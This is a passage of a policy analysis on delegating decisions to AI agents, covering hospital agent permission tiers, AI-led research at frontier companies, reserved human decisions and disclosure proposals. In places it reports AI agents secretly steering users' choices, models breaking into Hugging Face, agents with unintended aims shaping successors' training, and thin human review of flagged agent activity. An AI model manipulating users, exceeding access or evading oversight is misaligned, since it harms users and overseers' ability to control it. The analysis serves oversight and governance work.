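The study covers only people who chose to respond, at one company that is keen on AI. It also records what they wanted, which may differ from what they do under a deadline. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a fixed list of tasks to withhold from AI is "brittle", since the next model may change which tasks people want to withhold. Entries that name a decision's effect on people are less vulnerable to such changes.

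### Justifying an agent in writing

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that a team write down why it needs an agent before it builds one. An agent is a strong candidate if the task meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can fix the steps in advance.
- The information is unstructured, such as doctors' notes.
- The work involves acting in several computer systems.
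- Someone can check progress along the way.
- The team can limit the possible harm.
- The team expects a measurable advantage over simpler methods and says beforehand how large it must be.

Some conditions rule out an agent no matter how many criteria the task meets. These include a fixed procedure that already works adequately, results that nobody can verify, and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

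One of the two worked examples, software that comments on code, fails four of the six criteria, largely because the rules are explicit and the steps predictable. The team should therefore use a simpler AI tool. The other example, a group of agents that prepares hospital patients for discharge, passes all six. The team then writes a policy that divides the agents' actions into three tiers. The agents may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve the draft. The agents may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. If the team replaces the model, it must test these limits again.

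A strict reading of the proposal's rule would exclude its own hospital example, because discharging a patient has high stakes. The example is acceptable only because the third tier removes the most dangerous actions. Companies should therefore apply the exclusion to each action instead of the whole task, or they would rule out many useful agents that can do little harm.

The record's value also depends on the quality of its test. The hospital's agents must cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. If staff make a medication error with 10% of patients, they would average nine errors in 90 cases, and the agents would pass that part of the test with seven or fewer. Agents with the same error rate as staff would have about a 31% chance of passing it by luck. Arora and colleagues developed the proposal with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested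 it on a real project.

### Decisions inside AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI are also giving more of their own work to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. This matters to outsiders because an agent with aims its developers didn't intend could influence how they train and test its successors.

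*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, gathers what the companies have disclosed. AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The figure measures work, so agents don't necessarily make 26% of the decisions. Anthropic does not report full autonomy in any part of this work that it has measured. But people see little of what the agents do. Each week, Anthropic's staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of agent activity that its monitoring software flags.

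Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still make the most important decisions. It remains unclear which decisions the companies commit to reserving for people, however capable their agents become. Candidates for these non-delegable decisions include approving a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

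### What the companies' policies reserve

The companies' safety policies do assign some approvals to named people or bodies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report if the company goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to existing risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still described the older document as the foundation of the company's approach, but OpenAI overhauled its safety controls in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

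These approvals could still be nominal, for instance if a board approved a report on an AI system that the system itself had largely written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence if that happens.

Both companies have also set rules for the decisions their customers make with AI. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine and law enforcement. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions that affected consumers in fields such as law, health care and insurance.

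A supplier can enforce such a rule by closing the customer's account, which would hurt many businesses more than SB 947's $500 penalty. But although the supplier can see what the customer asks the model, it usually can't see whether a manager reads the answer before acting on it. The rules also don't cover the supplier's own choices about training and deployment. OpenAI has given its customers a clearer list of decisions that need a person than either company has published for its own research.

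### Three disclosures

Pistillo and colleagues would have a US government centre develop a reporting standard, under which AI developers would disclose three things about these decisions:

- the list of decisions they reserve for people
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions
- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway

The list is the easiest disclosure to produce, but a company could keep it vague. An entry such as "large training runs" means little without a figure for computing power or cost. It would also let the company avoid ever reporting a breach, since nobody could say which runs counted. A precise list would therefore make the third disclosure meaningful too.

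The second disclosure is a check for whether people approve proposals without properly reviewing them. US airport security has long used a similar test, in which software projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. In a recent trial that the report cites, AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, but the result is a good reason to test the people who approve an agent's proposals.

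Such tests are hard to run on rare decisions. If a board approves only a few large training runs a year, a company might plant only three flawed proposals among them, and a board that notices half of all flaws would still catch all three one time in eight. Companies could get better evidence by also testing the managers who approve smaller runs. They could also count the sound proposals that reviewers reject, since a manager who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The results will probably still overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

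### Whether companies will keep to their lists

A company with competitors has a reason to shorten its list, and the reason gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose a project takes 90 days of research and 10 days of human decisions. If AI agents made the decisions instantly, the company would save 10% of the time. Once AI makes the research ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and handing the decisions to agents would save more than half of that time. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to lead companies to hand over decisions as well as research.

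Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

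That argument is stronger for a pause than for a reserved decision. A company that pauses could lose its lead, whereas waiting two days for a committee adds little to a training run that lasts for months. Still, the episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces. Companies sometimes tighten their rules too. OpenAI's overhaul in August added 20% to computing overhead during development, eWeek reports. But that came the month after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and ideally a company would strengthen its list without an embarrassing incident to prompt it.

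The best defence of company lists is that developers know their systems better than any regulator. They know which account can start a training run and which setting turns off a monitor, and a law that named these would be out of date within weeks. This is a strong reason to let companies write the details, but it doesn't justify letting them keep the list secret or remove entries whenever they like.

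Publishing the lists would at least let employees, customers and journalists notice when a company removes an entry. Companies would give up little by doing so, because a list of reserved decisions needn't reveal how a model works. Laws can prompt publication. OpenAI, for example, published its May document to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. But such laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much decision-making they have handed to AI.

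An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its published list, if the auditor sees the evidence. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway. These gaps are real, even though Apollo itself tests AI developers' monitoring and could benefit from a rule requiring outside checks.

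A legal minimum would deal with competition more directly. The law could require people to make a few decisions at every leading developer, such as whether to deploy a new model or weaken the oversight of agents, and each company could add others. SB 947 works this way for employers, who may involve people in more decisions than the law requires. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules. A minimum in one country would still leave its companies exposed to competitors elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the list of required decisions short.

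The law could also let a company add a decision to its list immediately but require it to publish any removal, with its reasons, 30 days before the removal takes effect. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could then respond the same day, but outsiders would have a month to object if a developer wanted to let agents approve their own deployment.
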